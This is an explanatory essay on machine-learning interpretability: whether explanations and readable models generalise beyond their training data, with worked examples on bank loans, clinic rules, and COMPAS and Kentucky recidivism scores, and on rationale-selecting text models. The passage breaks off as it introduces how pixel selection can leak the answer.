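# Interpretability and generalisation when explanations are tied to the training data

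## What it means for a model, and for an explanation, to generalise

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model arrives at its predictions. A model is a rule that turns measurable inputs, called features, into a prediction. For example, it might use a defendant's age and past arrests to predict the risk of reoffending, or the pixels of a scan to predict a diagnosis. A learning algorithm, rather than a person, finds the rule by searching a large set of candidates for one that fits a collection of past cases, called the training data. The resulting rule may combine millions of numbers in a way that no person can follow.

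Engineers have two broad remedies. They can restrict the search to rules that people can read, such as a short checklist or a small decision tree (a sequence of yes/no questions that ends in a prediction). These readable models are often sparse, meaning they use only a few features. Alternatively, engineers can train whatever model predicts best and compute an explanation afterwards, often by fitting a simpler stand-in model to the original's outputs and reading that instead.

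Both remedies depend on data from a particular source. The training distribution is the source of the training examples, with all its regular and accidental patterns. It might be one hospital's records over three years. To estimate how a model will do on fresh cases, engineers set aside some examples from that source, called held-out data, and do not use them to fit the model. In practice, however, the model may be used on patients from another hospital or decade. Such a difference between sources is called a distribution shift, and data from the new source are called out-of-distribution.

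A model generalises when its predictions hold on examples it was not fitted to, and an explanation generalises when it still describes the model on inputs that played no part in deriving it. An explanation has to match the model, whether or not the model is right about the world, and this match is usually called faithfulness. For stand-in models, it is often measured by fidelity, the share of inputs on which the stand-in and the original give the same output. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a broader test, in which people who have read a faithful explanation should be better at guessing the model's answers to similar questions than people who have not.

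An explanation can reproduce most of an accurate model's behaviour and still miss what made the model accurate. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found an example in a dataset of medical insurance costs. A small neural network accounted for 87 percent of the variation in costs, and an ordinary linear model for 78 percent. Eshbaugh then trained a second linear model to mimic the network. It reproduced 92 percent of the variation in the network's outputs but accounted for only 67 percent of the variation in actual costs, less than the ordinary linear model. This is one network and one dataset, but a single case is enough to show that fidelity to a model does not guarantee accuracy.

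### Whether a readable model predicts well

Researchers dispute how often interpretable models lose accuracy in practice, partly because they have no agreed definition of "interpretable". Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, do not rely on one. They assume only that somebody can sort a set H of candidate models into those that count as interpretable and those that do not. The interpretable models form a smaller set, H_I. If H contains decision trees, for example, H_I might contain the trees below a certain depth. Requiring interpretability then means searching H_I instead of H, so its effect on accuracy can be studied as the effect of searching a smaller set.

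The quantity of interest is a model's risk, the probability that it misclassifies a new example from the training distribution. The learning algorithm has no access to the risk. It has only the error rate on the training examples, and in the analysis it picks the model for which that rate is lowest. The risk of the model it picks splits into two parts:

risk = approximation error + estimation error

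Approximation error is the lowest risk that any model in the set achieves. It depends on what the set can express, so more data does not reduce it. Estimation error is the gap between the chosen model's risk and that lowest risk. It arises because a finite sample is drawn partly by chance, so a model that happens to suit those examples can do better on them than the model with the lowest risk.

Restricting H to interpretable models can never lower the approximation error, because the best interpretable model also belongs to H. At best, the error stays the same, when one of the best models in H is already interpretable.

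Estimation error tends to move the other way, because a smaller set offers fewer chances of a lucky fit. For a set with a finite number of models, written |H|, Krishnamurthy (2017), in *Lecture 3*, a set of university course notes, derives a ceiling. Take a single model that someone fixed before seeing the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, the probability that its error rate on n examples differs from its risk by more than t is at most 2exp(−2nt²). With |H| models there are |H| opportunities for such a miss, so the probability that any model misses is at most 2|H|exp(−2nt²). Set this equal to a small tolerated probability of failure, δ, and solve for t. The chosen model can then look better than it is by at most t, and the best model can look worse than it is by at most t, which makes a gap of at most 2t:

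estimation error ≤ √( 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / n ), with probability at least 1 − δ

The bound depends on the number of models only through its logarithm, and it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so a hundred times as much data cuts it to a tenth. For infinite sets of models, Dziugaite and colleagues use a bound of the same general form, with the VC dimension in place of the logarithm. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the models in a set can label in every possible way.

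An example with invented numbers shows how the two errors trade off. A clinic has 40 yes/no answers about each patient and wants to predict who will return within a month. The readable set contains every rule that uses two of the answers. There are 780 pairs and 16 possible rules for each pair, so the set has at most 12,480 rules, and each fits in a four-line table. The larger set contains every rule that uses five answers. There are 658,008 combinations of five answers and about 4.3 billion rules for each, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ in all. The readable set lies inside the larger one because a two-answer rule is also a five-answer rule that ignores three answers. Suppose the best two-answer rule is wrong for 15 percent of patients and the best five-answer rule for 8 percent, and let δ be 0.05.

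| | Two answers (readable) | Five answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 15.0% | 8.0% |
| Ceiling on estimation error, 500 patients | 22.9% | 39.6% |
| **Ceiling on risk, 500 patients** | **37.9%** | **47.6%** |
| Ceiling on estimation error, 50,000 patients | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| **Ceiling on risk, 50,000 patients** | **17.3%** | **12.0%** |

The readable model has the lower ceiling on risk with 500 patients but not with 50,000. The ceilings cross at about 2,850 patients. The result at 50,000 is stronger, because the five-answer model then has a risk of at most 12 percent (with 95 percent probability) and no two-answer rule can get below 15 percent, so the readable model is worse. At 500 we can compare only the guarantees. The five-answer model's risk might be well below its ceiling, but a cautious clinic would choose the readable model because its ceiling is lower.

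Dziugaite and colleagues distinguish these ceilings from actual errors. A huge set of models may behave like a small one on the data at hand, in which case restricting it gains little. When the larger set contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error can also shrink in proportion to 1/n, much faster than 1/√n, and this can cancel the readable set's advantage of being smaller. Restriction may also increase computing time. Their example is a rule of the form "A or B or C", where each letter is a list of conditions that must all hold. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no fast algorithm learns such rules in that compact form, but a fast algorithm does learn equivalent rules written as one very long list of conditions.

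The analysis holds only under two assumptions. The first is that someone chooses which models count as interpretable without looking at the training examples. If an engineer inspects the fitted model and only then declares it readable, the set of interpretable models depends on the sample, and Dziugaite and colleagues leave that case as an open problem. The second assumption, which matters more here, is that the training examples and the new examples come independently from the same source. The clinic's table therefore holds for next month's patients only if they resemble last year's, and it supports no conclusion about either model for a clinic in another city.

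### Whether an explanation stays true of the model

The same-source assumption does more damage for explanations, as an example with two features shows. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives the example in symbols, and I use an invented bank here. In the town where the bank collects its training data, one large employer pays all wages into accounts at this bank, so every loan applicant with a steady job has a wage account and nobody else does. The bank's model approves exactly the applicants with a wage account. An analyst fits a stand-in to the model's decisions, and the stand-in approves exactly the applicants with a steady job.

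Half of the 1,000 training applicants have both features and half have neither. The stand-in gives the same output as the model for all of them, and for all 200 held-out applicants. The explanation is therefore perfect by the usual measure, even though it includes a feature that the model does not use.

The bank then opens a branch in a second town. Half of the applicants there have steady jobs and half have wage accounts, but the two are unrelated, so 1,000 applicants fall into four groups of 250. The model and the stand-in agree on the 500 applicants who have both features or neither, but disagree on the 500 who have only one. Fidelity falls to 500 in 1,000, the same as random guessing.

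In Lakkaraju and colleagues' version, the true outcome follows the feature that the stand-in uses. For the bank, this would mean that people with steady jobs repay and others do not. In the second town, the stand-in is then right about every applicant, while the model it is supposed to describe is right about half. A manager who had read the explanation would have approved the model for the new branch, reasoning that steady employment matters everywhere.

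The analyst could not have caught the mistake by collecting more data from the first town. Suppose she adds another 10,000 applicants and refits. A rule based on jobs and a rule based on accounts both match every one of the model's decisions, so the fitting procedure picks one arbitrarily, perhaps by the order of the columns. Both rules also score perfectly on a fresh held-out sample. A larger sample reduces estimation error but not this fault, because the two rules differ only on kinds of applicant that the first town never produces. Fidelity is an average over the source, where those applicants have probability zero, so they do not affect it. Real features seldom agree perfectly, but if jobs and accounts disagreed for one applicant in a hundred, the wrong rule would still score 99 percent, and few analysts would reject an explanation with that score.

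Some definitions of a "generalisable" explanation have the same weakness. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) measures how much the most frequent explanations overlap between two separate samples of images on which a model shows the same behaviour. Full overlap is useful evidence that an explanation does not depend on a few unusual images. But if the analyst split her applicants into two halves and her procedure broke the tie the same way in both, she would also get full overlap, even though the explanation was wrong.

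An input on which the features disagree exposes the error. The analyst can wait for such an input from the second town, or she can make one. If she takes an applicant with both features and removes the job but keeps the account, the model still approves. Lakkaraju and colleagues use this idea in fitting the stand-in. Their method, ROPE, looks for the stand-in with the smallest worst-case disagreement with the model across small changes to a few features of each input.

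They also measured how much fidelity real explanations lose when moved to a new population. Their data covered 31,000 defendants on bail in two states, 19,000 students in two school districts and 22,000 patients in two Californian counties. They built explanations of a five-layer neural network using data from one state, district or county and tested them on the other. MUSE, which summarises a model as a set of if-then rules, fell from a fidelity of 0.75 to 0.59 on bail, from 0.66 to 0.51 on graduation and from 0.79 to 0.61 on health, a relative loss of more than a fifth in each case. LIME and SHAP, which fit linear models to altered copies of individual inputs, lost between 12 and 19 percent. The most accurate version of ROPE lost only 3 to 7 percent, and it started from a slightly higher fidelity than the other methods. A version limited to one linear formula lost even less, but its fidelity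 on bail started at only 0.61.

These figures compare training data with shifted data and include no held-out data from the training distribution, so ordinary overfitting may account for some of the loss. ROPE also protects only against the kinds of change that its user thought to include. Still, the pattern fits the bank example, since MUSE uses the training data unaltered and loses the most, while the methods that alter inputs lose less. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a more controlled experiment, in which an explainer fitted to a toy network's internal activity became steadily less faithful as the inputs moved further from the training distribution.

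When the data shift, a model can become less accurate without its explanation becoming less faithful, or the reverse. Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian house prices using only the middle 80 percent of the income range, along with a linear model to approximate it. Within that range, the linear model accounted for about 65 percent of the variation in the network's outputs. In the poorest tenth, this fidelity fell to 29 percent, although the network's error hardly rose. In the richest tenth, fidelity stayed at about 65 percent, but the network's error grew by nearly four fifths, and the linear model predicted prices better than the network did. An engineer who monitored only fidelity would have suspected a problem in the poorest tenth and missed the rise in error in the richest.

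Perhaps a better stand-in would hold under every data distribution. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) ask when this is possible. They measure interpretability by the depth of a decision tree, rather than by the yes/no judgment of Dziugaite and colleagues. If the questions in the tree are simple enough (technically, if they have bounded VC dimension), there are only three possibilities: trees cannot approximate the model to arbitrary accuracy; they can, but no limit on their depth holds across distributions; or one fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every accuracy.

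Suppose a model answers "yes" inside a circle, and we want to explain it with a tree whose questions each ask on which side of a straight line a point falls. If all the lines must run in the same direction, no tree works. If the lines can run in any direction, some tree always works, but Bressan and colleagues expect it to need more and more questions as the data concentrate near the circle's edge. If no data ever fall in a thin ring around the edge, a polygon drawn through the ring separates inside from outside, so a fixed number of questions is enough. In general, though, the theorem guarantees a small tree for each distribution, but not the same tree for all of them, so a tree fitted in the first town is not guaranteed to work in the second.

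The bank's problem also occurs inside trained networks. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training data equally well, because every training string satisfied both or neither. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets; the other also requires correct nesting, so that no bracket closes before it opens. All 270 models reached at least 99 percent accuracy on held-out strings. On 1,000 strings with equal counts but faulty nesting, some models followed the counting rule, some followed the nesting rule, and a small group used only the first bracket.

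Li and colleagues then disabled the models' attention patterns, which determine how much weight a Transformer gives to each earlier symbol, by forcing the weights to be equal. This lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average, but the effects on unfamiliar strings were substantial. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. So even an experiment that changes a network's internals can mislead when all of its inputs come from the training distribution, in this case by suggesting that the attention patterns hardly matter.

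The same study also provides the best evidence that same-source observations can carry information about behaviour elsewhere. Some models had attention patterns that tracked nesting errors, visible on familiar strings alone, and these models were more likely to follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. The link is only statistical, though. Some of the patterns that predicted the nesting rule worked against it, and the models followed the rule better once those patterns were removed. Li and colleagues could establish the link because they knew both candidate rules and had hundreds of sibling models to test on strings where the rules gave different answers. Someone with one large model and its training data has neither the candidate rules nor the sibling models, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still lists detecting generalisation failures as a significant challenge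 for interpretability.

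## Risk scores that use a handful of features

Courts in the United States use risk scores to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The scores estimate the risk of recidivism, which means committing another offence within a set period, often two years. Much of the research on whether a short, readable score can do this uses data from Broward County, Florida, because the news organisation ProPublica released the records of 11,757 people scored there in 2013 and 2014.

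Broward used COMPAS, a commercial tool owned by Equivant. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, a defendant answers 137 questions after arrest, including whether a parent has ever been in prison and how many friends take illegal drugs. COMPAS turns the answers into a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. Equivant keeps the formula secret. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), courts had used COMPAS on more than a million people since 1998.

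### Two features instead of 137

In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) compared COMPAS scores with whether defendants reoffended over the next two years and found the scores correct 61 percent of the time. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, asked how many features a model needs to match COMPAS. They used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, their model with seven features was right for 66.6 percent of defendants and COMPAS for 65.4 percent. A model with only two features, age and number of previous convictions, did about as well as COMPAS. More flexible types of model did no better.

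Dressel and Farid also gave a few facts about 1,000 defendants to people recruited online who had no relevant training. The crowd was right in 67 percent of cases and COMPAS in 65.2 percent, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Court Software No Better Than Mechanical Turk at Predicting Repeat Crime*. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, a replication on the same data, found 65 percent for COMPAS, 68 percent for the researchers' own logistic regression and 64 percent for lay people who learned the right answer after each case. Without this feedback, lay people were right in 62 percent of cases.

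None of these figures is high. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* describes 7,214 Broward records, in which 3,743 people did not reoffend within two years. Always predicting that a person will not reoffend would therefore be right 52 percent of the time. COMPAS is about 13 percentage points more accurate than that, and a model with only two features can match it.

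A reader can work out a two-feature prediction by hand. A set of teaching notes, *Binary classification (logistic model)*, fits its own logistic regression to age and number of priors and prints the results for four defendants. A 20-year-old has a predicted risk of 52.6 percent with no priors and 60.5 percent with two. For a 40-year-old, the figures are 29.1 and 36.1 percent. Those numbers are enough to recover the formula:

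total = 1.10 − 0.050 × age + 0.160 × priors

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−total))

For a 30-year-old with three priors, the total is 1.10 − 1.50 + 0.48 = 0.08, which gives a probability of 52 percent. This is above one half, so the model predicts a new offence. At 40, the same person would have a probability of 40 percent, and the model would predict no new offence. A yes/no prediction doesn't require the exponential, because the model predicts a new offence whenever a person's age is below about 22 plus 3.2 years for each prior.

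CORELS, an algorithm by Angelino and colleagues, produces another readable kind of model, a short list of if-then rules. It also proves that no other list it could have chosen scores better on the training data, after a penalty for length. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) report in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* that Angelino and colleagues likewise found COMPAS no more accurate than very simple models based on age and criminal history.

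If the accuracy is the same, the secret formula has drawbacks and no benefit to offset them. In Wisconsin, a defendant named Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS as a violation of his right to due process. If a clerk enters an answer wrongly, a defendant who cannot see the formula will struggle to show that the error changed the score. Judges also know things that are in no database. With a table of points, as Wang and colleagues suggest, a judge could subtract three points for completed drug treatment to offset four points for old drug arrests. A judge who sees only a "7" from COMPAS cannot tell how much such a fact should count.

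Because COMPAS is secret, outsiders also had to explain it with stand-in models, and one of these probably misled them. ProPublica's reporters fitted a regression to the COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect even after they allowed for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and a co-author of Wang's, later examined the scores with other colleagues. They found that COMPAS does not seem to have the linear relationship with age that the regression assumed, or to depend on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. If they are right, the reporters made the same mistake as the analyst at the invented bank, whose stand-in used a feature that the model ignored. But Rudin and her colleagues were also working from outside, and only Equivant can settle whether COMPAS depends on race.

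Anyone can read the two-feature model's formula and see that it contains no term for race, but this does not make its mistakes equal across groups. Rudin and her colleagues found that even a model based on age alone produced a disparity between Black and white defendants similar to the one ProPublica had reported.

### Point tables from Florida and Kentucky

Wang and colleagues tested a wider range of models on two sets of records. They used the 1,954 Broward defendants for whom they could also calculate the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a published risk score that many American courts use, and about 250,000 defendants from the state of Kentucky. They trained models to predict six types of offence over six months and over two years, and measured accuracy by AUC. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to one who did not. It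 is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

Their most readable models came from RiskSLIM, an algorithm that searches directly for whole-number points. A simpler recipe, which *Psychological AI* calls select-regress-and-round, picks a few features, fits a regression and rounds the weights afterwards. For any new offence within two years, RiskSLIM found these tables, in which each row that applies adds one point:

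| Broward | Kentucky |
|---|---|
| Aged 31 or younger at the current charge | 2 or more prior arrests |
| 4 or more prior misdemeanour charges | 3 or more prior arrests |
| Any charge in the last three years | 5 or more prior arrests |

In both places the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(2 − points)), so zero, one, two and three points correspond to risks of 12, 27, 50 and 73 percent. The Kentucky table has three rows but uses only one feature.

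The two tables can rank the same people in opposite order, as two invented defendants show. Ana is 25 and has one earlier arrest, a year ago, on a single charge. Ben is 45 and has five earlier arrests, each for one misdemeanour, the last of them ten years ago. All the charges led to convictions. In the Broward table, Ana gets one point for her age and one for the recent charge, so her risk is 50 percent. Ben gets one point for his misdemeanours, so his risk is 27 percent. In the Kentucky table, Ana gets no points and has a risk of 12 percent, while Ben gets three points and has a risk of 73 percent.

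In Broward, the table reached an AUC of 0.624, close to COMPAS at 0.631 and above the PSA at 0.605. Logistic regressions and similar linear models that could use every feature did best, at 0.670. Because there were so few defendants, results varied by about 0.02 between test portions, so small gaps are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

The Kentucky results are more precise, varying by only 0.003 or 0.004, and the short table clearly scored lower there than XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees and that no person can follow as a whole. The table reached 0.708, against 0.759 for XGBoost. Across the six types of offence over two years, the tables scored between 0.027 and 0.051 lower than XGBoost.

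Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that interpretable models involve no practical loss of accuracy for this purpose. That conclusion depends on a different model, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which came within 0.01 of XGBoost on all six two-year tasks. An EBM fits a separate curve for each feature, plus a few for pairs of features, and adds up their values. An analyst can inspect every curve, and an expert can correct one that looks wrong. But there may be a curve for every feature in the data, which is too many to add up by hand in a courtroom. Another model used 14 features, each cut at a few thresholds, and reached 0.748. In Kentucky, then, a model with about a dozen features recovers most of the lost accuracy, but its table has 28 rows and fractional weights.

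Wang and colleagues also write that RiskSLIM did as well as the best black boxes in Broward. In their own figures, though, it scored 0.016 to 0.058 below the best of the larger models on all six two-year tasks. With only 1,954 defendants, some of those gaps may be due to chance, but all six are in the same direction.

In Broward no method was consistently best, and simple linear models often beat the complex ones. In Kentucky XGBoost beat the other large models in all twelve comparisons, though by small margins. The number of records probably explains some of the difference between the two places. This is the same trade-off between estimation and approximation error as in the clinic example.

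### Whether a score travels

Courts often adopt a score from elsewhere with little adjustment. To test this practice, Wang and colleagues trained models in one place and tried them in the other, using only the features that both sets of records contained. The AUCs for any new offence within two years were as follows:

| Model | Trained and tested in Broward | Trained in Kentucky, tested in Broward | Trained and tested in Kentucky | Trained in Broward, tested in Kentucky |
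|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point table (RiskSLIM) | 0.622 | 0.568 | 0.704 | 0.649 |
| Single decision tree | 0.629 | 0.595 | 0.746 | 0.626 |
| EBM | 0.663 | 0.612 | 0.750 | 0.704 |
| Logistic regression, many features | 0.669 | 0.615 | 0.739 | 0.664 |
| XGBoost | 0.659 | 0.617 | 0.757 | 0.689 |

Every model performed worse outside the place where it was trained. The Kentucky models give the better evidence of a real difference between the places, because they had more than a hundred times as many training records as the Broward models and still performed worse than them in Broward. The Broward models did worse in Kentucky both because the population is different and because they had far less training data than the Kentucky models, and the experiment does not separate these two causes.

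The point tables lost about 0.055 in each direction, in the middle of the range, so using few features neither protected them nor made them especially fragile. Going from Broward to Kentucky, the single decision tree, which is also readable, lost the most (0.120) and the EBM lost the least (0.046). But the point tables had scored lower to begin with, so the Kentucky table scored 0.568 in Broward, not far above guessing. The EBM from Broward ranked Kentucky's defendants as well as the point table that RiskSLIM had fitted to Kentucky's own records.

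The Kentucky data showed no sign of this. When Wang and colleagues refitted the table on five overlapping portions of the records, RiskSLIM returned the same table for four of them. They reasonably take this as a sign that the tables do not depend on the exact sample. But, as with the bank analyst's two halves, agreement within one source is no evidence about another source.

Age is one reason for the losses. In Broward the rate of new offences is highest between 18 and 29, while in Kentucky it peaks in the early to mid thirties. Almost all the Broward tables include age. Wang and colleagues write that none of the Kentucky tables do, although their printed tables for violent offences and felonies include it. The definitions also differ. In Broward, any new charge counted as recidivism, because restricting the data to convictions would have left only 1,297 people. In Kentucky, only charges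 that led to a conviction counted, both as recidivism and in the records of past offences. The experiment therefore changed the meaning of the features and the outcome along with the population, so it cannot show how well a score would transfer between two places with identical definitions.

AUC also can't show whether a score's stated probabilities are right, because it depends only on the order of the scores. By these definitions, 45.5 percent of the Broward defendants reoffended within two years, compared with 20.4 percent of those in Kentucky. If Kentucky's defendants received points at the same rate as Broward's, the Broward table would put their risk at more than twice the actual rate.

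A readable score does have one advantage here, since people can question it before they use it. A judge in Kentucky who receives the Broward table can see that it adds a point for being 31 or younger, and can ask the state's statisticians whether people of that age reoffend more often there. Someone who receives an XGBoost model with hundreds of trees has no such simple rule to check. Being able to question the score helps only if somebody does so and there is local data to answer with.

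Wang and colleagues recommend that each place train its own model and update it from time to time. The PSA's designers took the opposite approach and developed one score from 1.5 million cases in about 300 jurisdictions. It uses seven factors, such as a pending charge (three points) or an age of 22 or younger (two points). In Kentucky its AUC was 0.711, slightly above the 0.708 of the local point table and well above the 0.649 of the point table from Broward. Local data therefore improved on the national score in Kentucky only when used to fit a larger model than a short table, such as the EBM, which had an AUC of 0.751. In Broward the PSA's AUC was about 0.02 lower than the local point table's, a difference within the variation between test portions.

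### Why a simple model might be good enough

Rudin has argued since 2019 that engineers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards, and that doing so will rarely reduce accuracy. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) set out and criticise her reasoning in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. They define the trade-off she disputes as the claim that, for some real-world tasks, a model's performance cannot rise without its explainability falling. Leblanc and Germain (2024), in *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, reproduce eight charts from published papers that show accuracy falling as interpretability rises, and object that this relationship has become a common belief although no one has rigorously established it.

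Rudin's main argument concerns the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is within a small tolerance of the lowest error among all the models an engineer could consider. If the set is large, it contains models that work in many different ways, and Rudin argues that at least one of them will typically be simple. Choosing that model adds at most the tolerance to the lowest possible error.

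*Shapley variable importance cloud* gives an example of such a set. It generates 350 logistic regressions from the Broward data, all nearly as good as the best one. This confirms that many different models can fit these records about equally well. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, which needs a simple model that performs about as well as complex ones, because all 350 models use the same six yes/no features and are therefore simple.

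Rudin and Lesia Semenova, who has worked with her on the argument, expect it to hold especially when outcomes are noisy. A short calculation shows why. Suppose the records give the wrong outcome for a fraction ρ of people, whatever their features, perhaps because the police never detected the offence. A model that is wrong about a fraction e of the true outcomes will disagree with the records in two situations: when the model is wrong and the record right, or when the model is right and the record wrong. Adding them gives

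measured error = e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

so noise shrinks the gap between any two models by a factor of 1 − 2ρ. Let a complex model be wrong for 5 percent of people and a simple one for 15 percent, and let the records be wrong for 30 percent. The measured errors are 32 and 36 percent. A gap of 10 points has become a gap of 4, and with a tolerance of 5 points the simple model now belongs to the Rashomon set.

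Whether this should reassure a court depends on where the noise comes from. If chance events in people's lives decide who reoffends, no model can predict that noise, and the simple model really is only 4 points less accurate. If the noise comes from errors in the records, the simple model is still 10 points worse at predicting what people do, but the measured gap is only 4 points. The invented models would appear to be right 68 and 64 percent of the time, about the range of the Broward results, so close scores on noisy records don't rule out a large difference in how well two models predict actual offences.

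The Kentucky results also show how much Rudin's argument depends on its two undefined terms, "almost equally accurate" and "simple". With XGBoost as the best model and a tolerance of 0.01 in AUC, the EBM belongs to the Rashomon set and the three-row table does not. The results therefore confirm the argument for a reader who counts the EBM as simple, but not for one who wants a score that fits on a card.

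### Where the cost is real

Crook and colleagues accept much of Rudin's case but doubt that it extends to every kind of data. They believe that some fields contain "hidden patterns", combinations of inputs that help prediction but are too complex for a simple model to use. They point to image recognition and language, where engineers spent decades writing features by hand or deriving them with general-purpose methods, with inadequate results. Performance improved greatly once neural networks learned their own features from large amounts of data. Their most prominent example is language models, which began to write coherent text as they grew.

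People could not simply write down the missing features. Almost everyone can recognise a face or follow a sentence, but nobody knows how to express these skills as rules about the pixels or fragments of words that a program receives. Rudin recommends that engineers study a model's mistakes, invent better features and repeat until a simple model performs as well as a complex one. Crook and colleagues reply that researchers in vision and language tried this for a long time without success.

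This is good evidence that readable models performed worse in practice, but it does not prove that no readable model could work. Computing power and the amount of data grew over the same period, so the older methods never had the resources that neural networks later had. Crook and colleagues say only that simpler approaches "may be incapable" of learning the patterns. Still, anyone who claims that a sparse model could match a large network on photographs or text would have to produce one, and the court records do not show that this is possible.

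Rudin suspects that the hidden patterns complex models seem to find are often accidents of the training data that don't hold elsewhere. Wang and colleagues' experiment partially tests this, though it wasn't designed to. If complex models relied more on local accidents than simple ones, their performance should have fallen more when they were applied in a new place. XGBoost's performance fell by 0.042 when it was moved from Kentucky to Broward, compared with 0.054 for the point table, and by 0.068 in the other direction, compared with 0.055. On these records, the complex model was no more dependent on where it was trained than the simple one.

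Each side's evidence comes mainly from the kind of data that suits it. The court comparisons use tables whose columns already mean something to a person, such as age or number of arrests, and whose outcomes are hard for anyone to predict. *Do machine learning methods outperform traditional statistical models in crime prediction?* notes that, according to many earlier comparisons, machine learning is unlikely to make a noticeable difference without good predictors and reasonably balanced outcomes. Richer records can make a difference even in the courts. Skeem and colleagues, as summarised by Wang and colleagues, compared algorithms with people on three datasets and found that the algorithms' lead was especially large when many risk factors were available.

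Images and text differ from court records in both respects. The outcome is usually predictable, since people can name the object in a photograph, and the individual inputs mean nothing. Leblanc and Germain conclude that an engineer can make a model for tabular data more readable by cutting the number of inputs, but with images must first find something in the pixels that a person would recognise, such as a tail or an ear, before keeping the list short. The rows of a fixed score cannot refer to the same thing in every photograph, because the pixel that shows an ear in one may show the sky in another. A model that relies on a few pixels or words must therefore choose them afresh for each example.

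## Models that select a few words or pixels before they predict

A model that selects features separately for each example usually has two parts. A selector reads the whole input and picks a small piece of it, and a predictor makes its prediction from that piece alone. Given a hotel review, the selector might pick the words "filthy carpet", and the predictor would rate the hotel's cleanliness from those two words. Researchers call the selected piece a rationale and present it to the user as the explanation. This design seems to guarantee that the explanation leaves nothing out, because the predictor cannot use words it never receives.

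Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) proposed this design for text in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. Nobody had marked the important words in their training data, so the selector had to learn from the reviewers' ratings alone. They trained two neural networks together to minimise one cost:

cost = (prediction − rating)² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (breaks)

The engineer sets the two penalties, λ₁ and λ₂. The last term penalises breaks, which are points where a selected word is next to an unselected one, so it favours phrases over scattered words.

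Because each word is either selected or left out, the loss changes in jumps, but the usual training methods need it to change smoothly. The selector therefore gives each word a probability of being selected. At each step, the training algorithm draws a few selections according to those probabilities, computes their losses and shifts probability towards the selections with lower loss. It also adjusts the predictor to do better on the selections drawn.

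Lei and colleagues tested the method on beer reviews, which average 145 words and come with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. Reviewers who like a beer's smell tend to like its appearance too, so a model could predict one rating from words about the other. To prevent this, the researchers trained on a subset of reviews in which the ratings were less correlated. On 994 reviews where people had marked the topic of each sentence, 96 percent of the words selected for appearance came from sentences about appearance. The figure was 81 percent for a network that weights words by attention and 38 percent for a simple linear classifier. The quality of the explanations depended partly on the choice of training data, because the model had no other way to learn to tell smell from appearance.

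### Accuracy against brevity

The penalty λ₁ acts as a price per word. Suppose that for one invented review the lowest squared error the predictor can reach is 0.060 with one word, 0.020 with four, 0.012 with twelve and 0.010 with forty. If we ignore breaks, the cheapest selection depends on the price as follows:

| Penalty per word | Cheapest selection | Squared error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
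| 0.02 | 1 word | 0.060 | 0.080 |
| 0.005 | 4 words | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 0.0005 | 12 words | 0.012 | 0.018 |
| 0.00005 | 40 words | 0.010 | 0.012 |

An engineer can train the model once at each penalty on the number of selected words, then plot accuracy against that number. In this example, going from one word to four removes most of the error, while going from twelve to forty removes almost none, so few people would want the longest explanation.

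Lei and colleagues traced this curve for the beer reviews and found that the error came close to that of a network with the full text even when the selector kept only a few words. They also tested the method on finding similar questions on a technical help forum, where the score is higher when similar questions appear nearer the top of the list. The score rose from 53.0 with the full body of each question to 54.6 with a selection of 12 percent of the words. This is probably because long questions contain a lot of irrelevant detail, but some of the gain may come from the titles, which the selector could also use and which scored 60.0 on their own.

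Accuracy does not always rise as the model keeps more words. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025), Liu, Niu and colleagues trained a standard model of this kind on beer reviews and made it keep about 10, 20 or 30 percent of the words. Its accuracy was 79.7, 86.3 and 84.3 percent on appearance, and 82.9, 84.5 and 81.8 percent on aroma. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may explain some of the variation. But a predictor given 30 percent of the words should be able to do at least as well as one given 20 percent, so the drops suggest that joint training does not reliably find the best selection.

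### How the choice of pixels can give away the answer

A point on the curve describes the selected words only if the predictor relies on their content. The predictor may not need that content, because the selector receives the whole input and can compute the answer and encode it in its choice of features. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Have We Learned to Explain?*.

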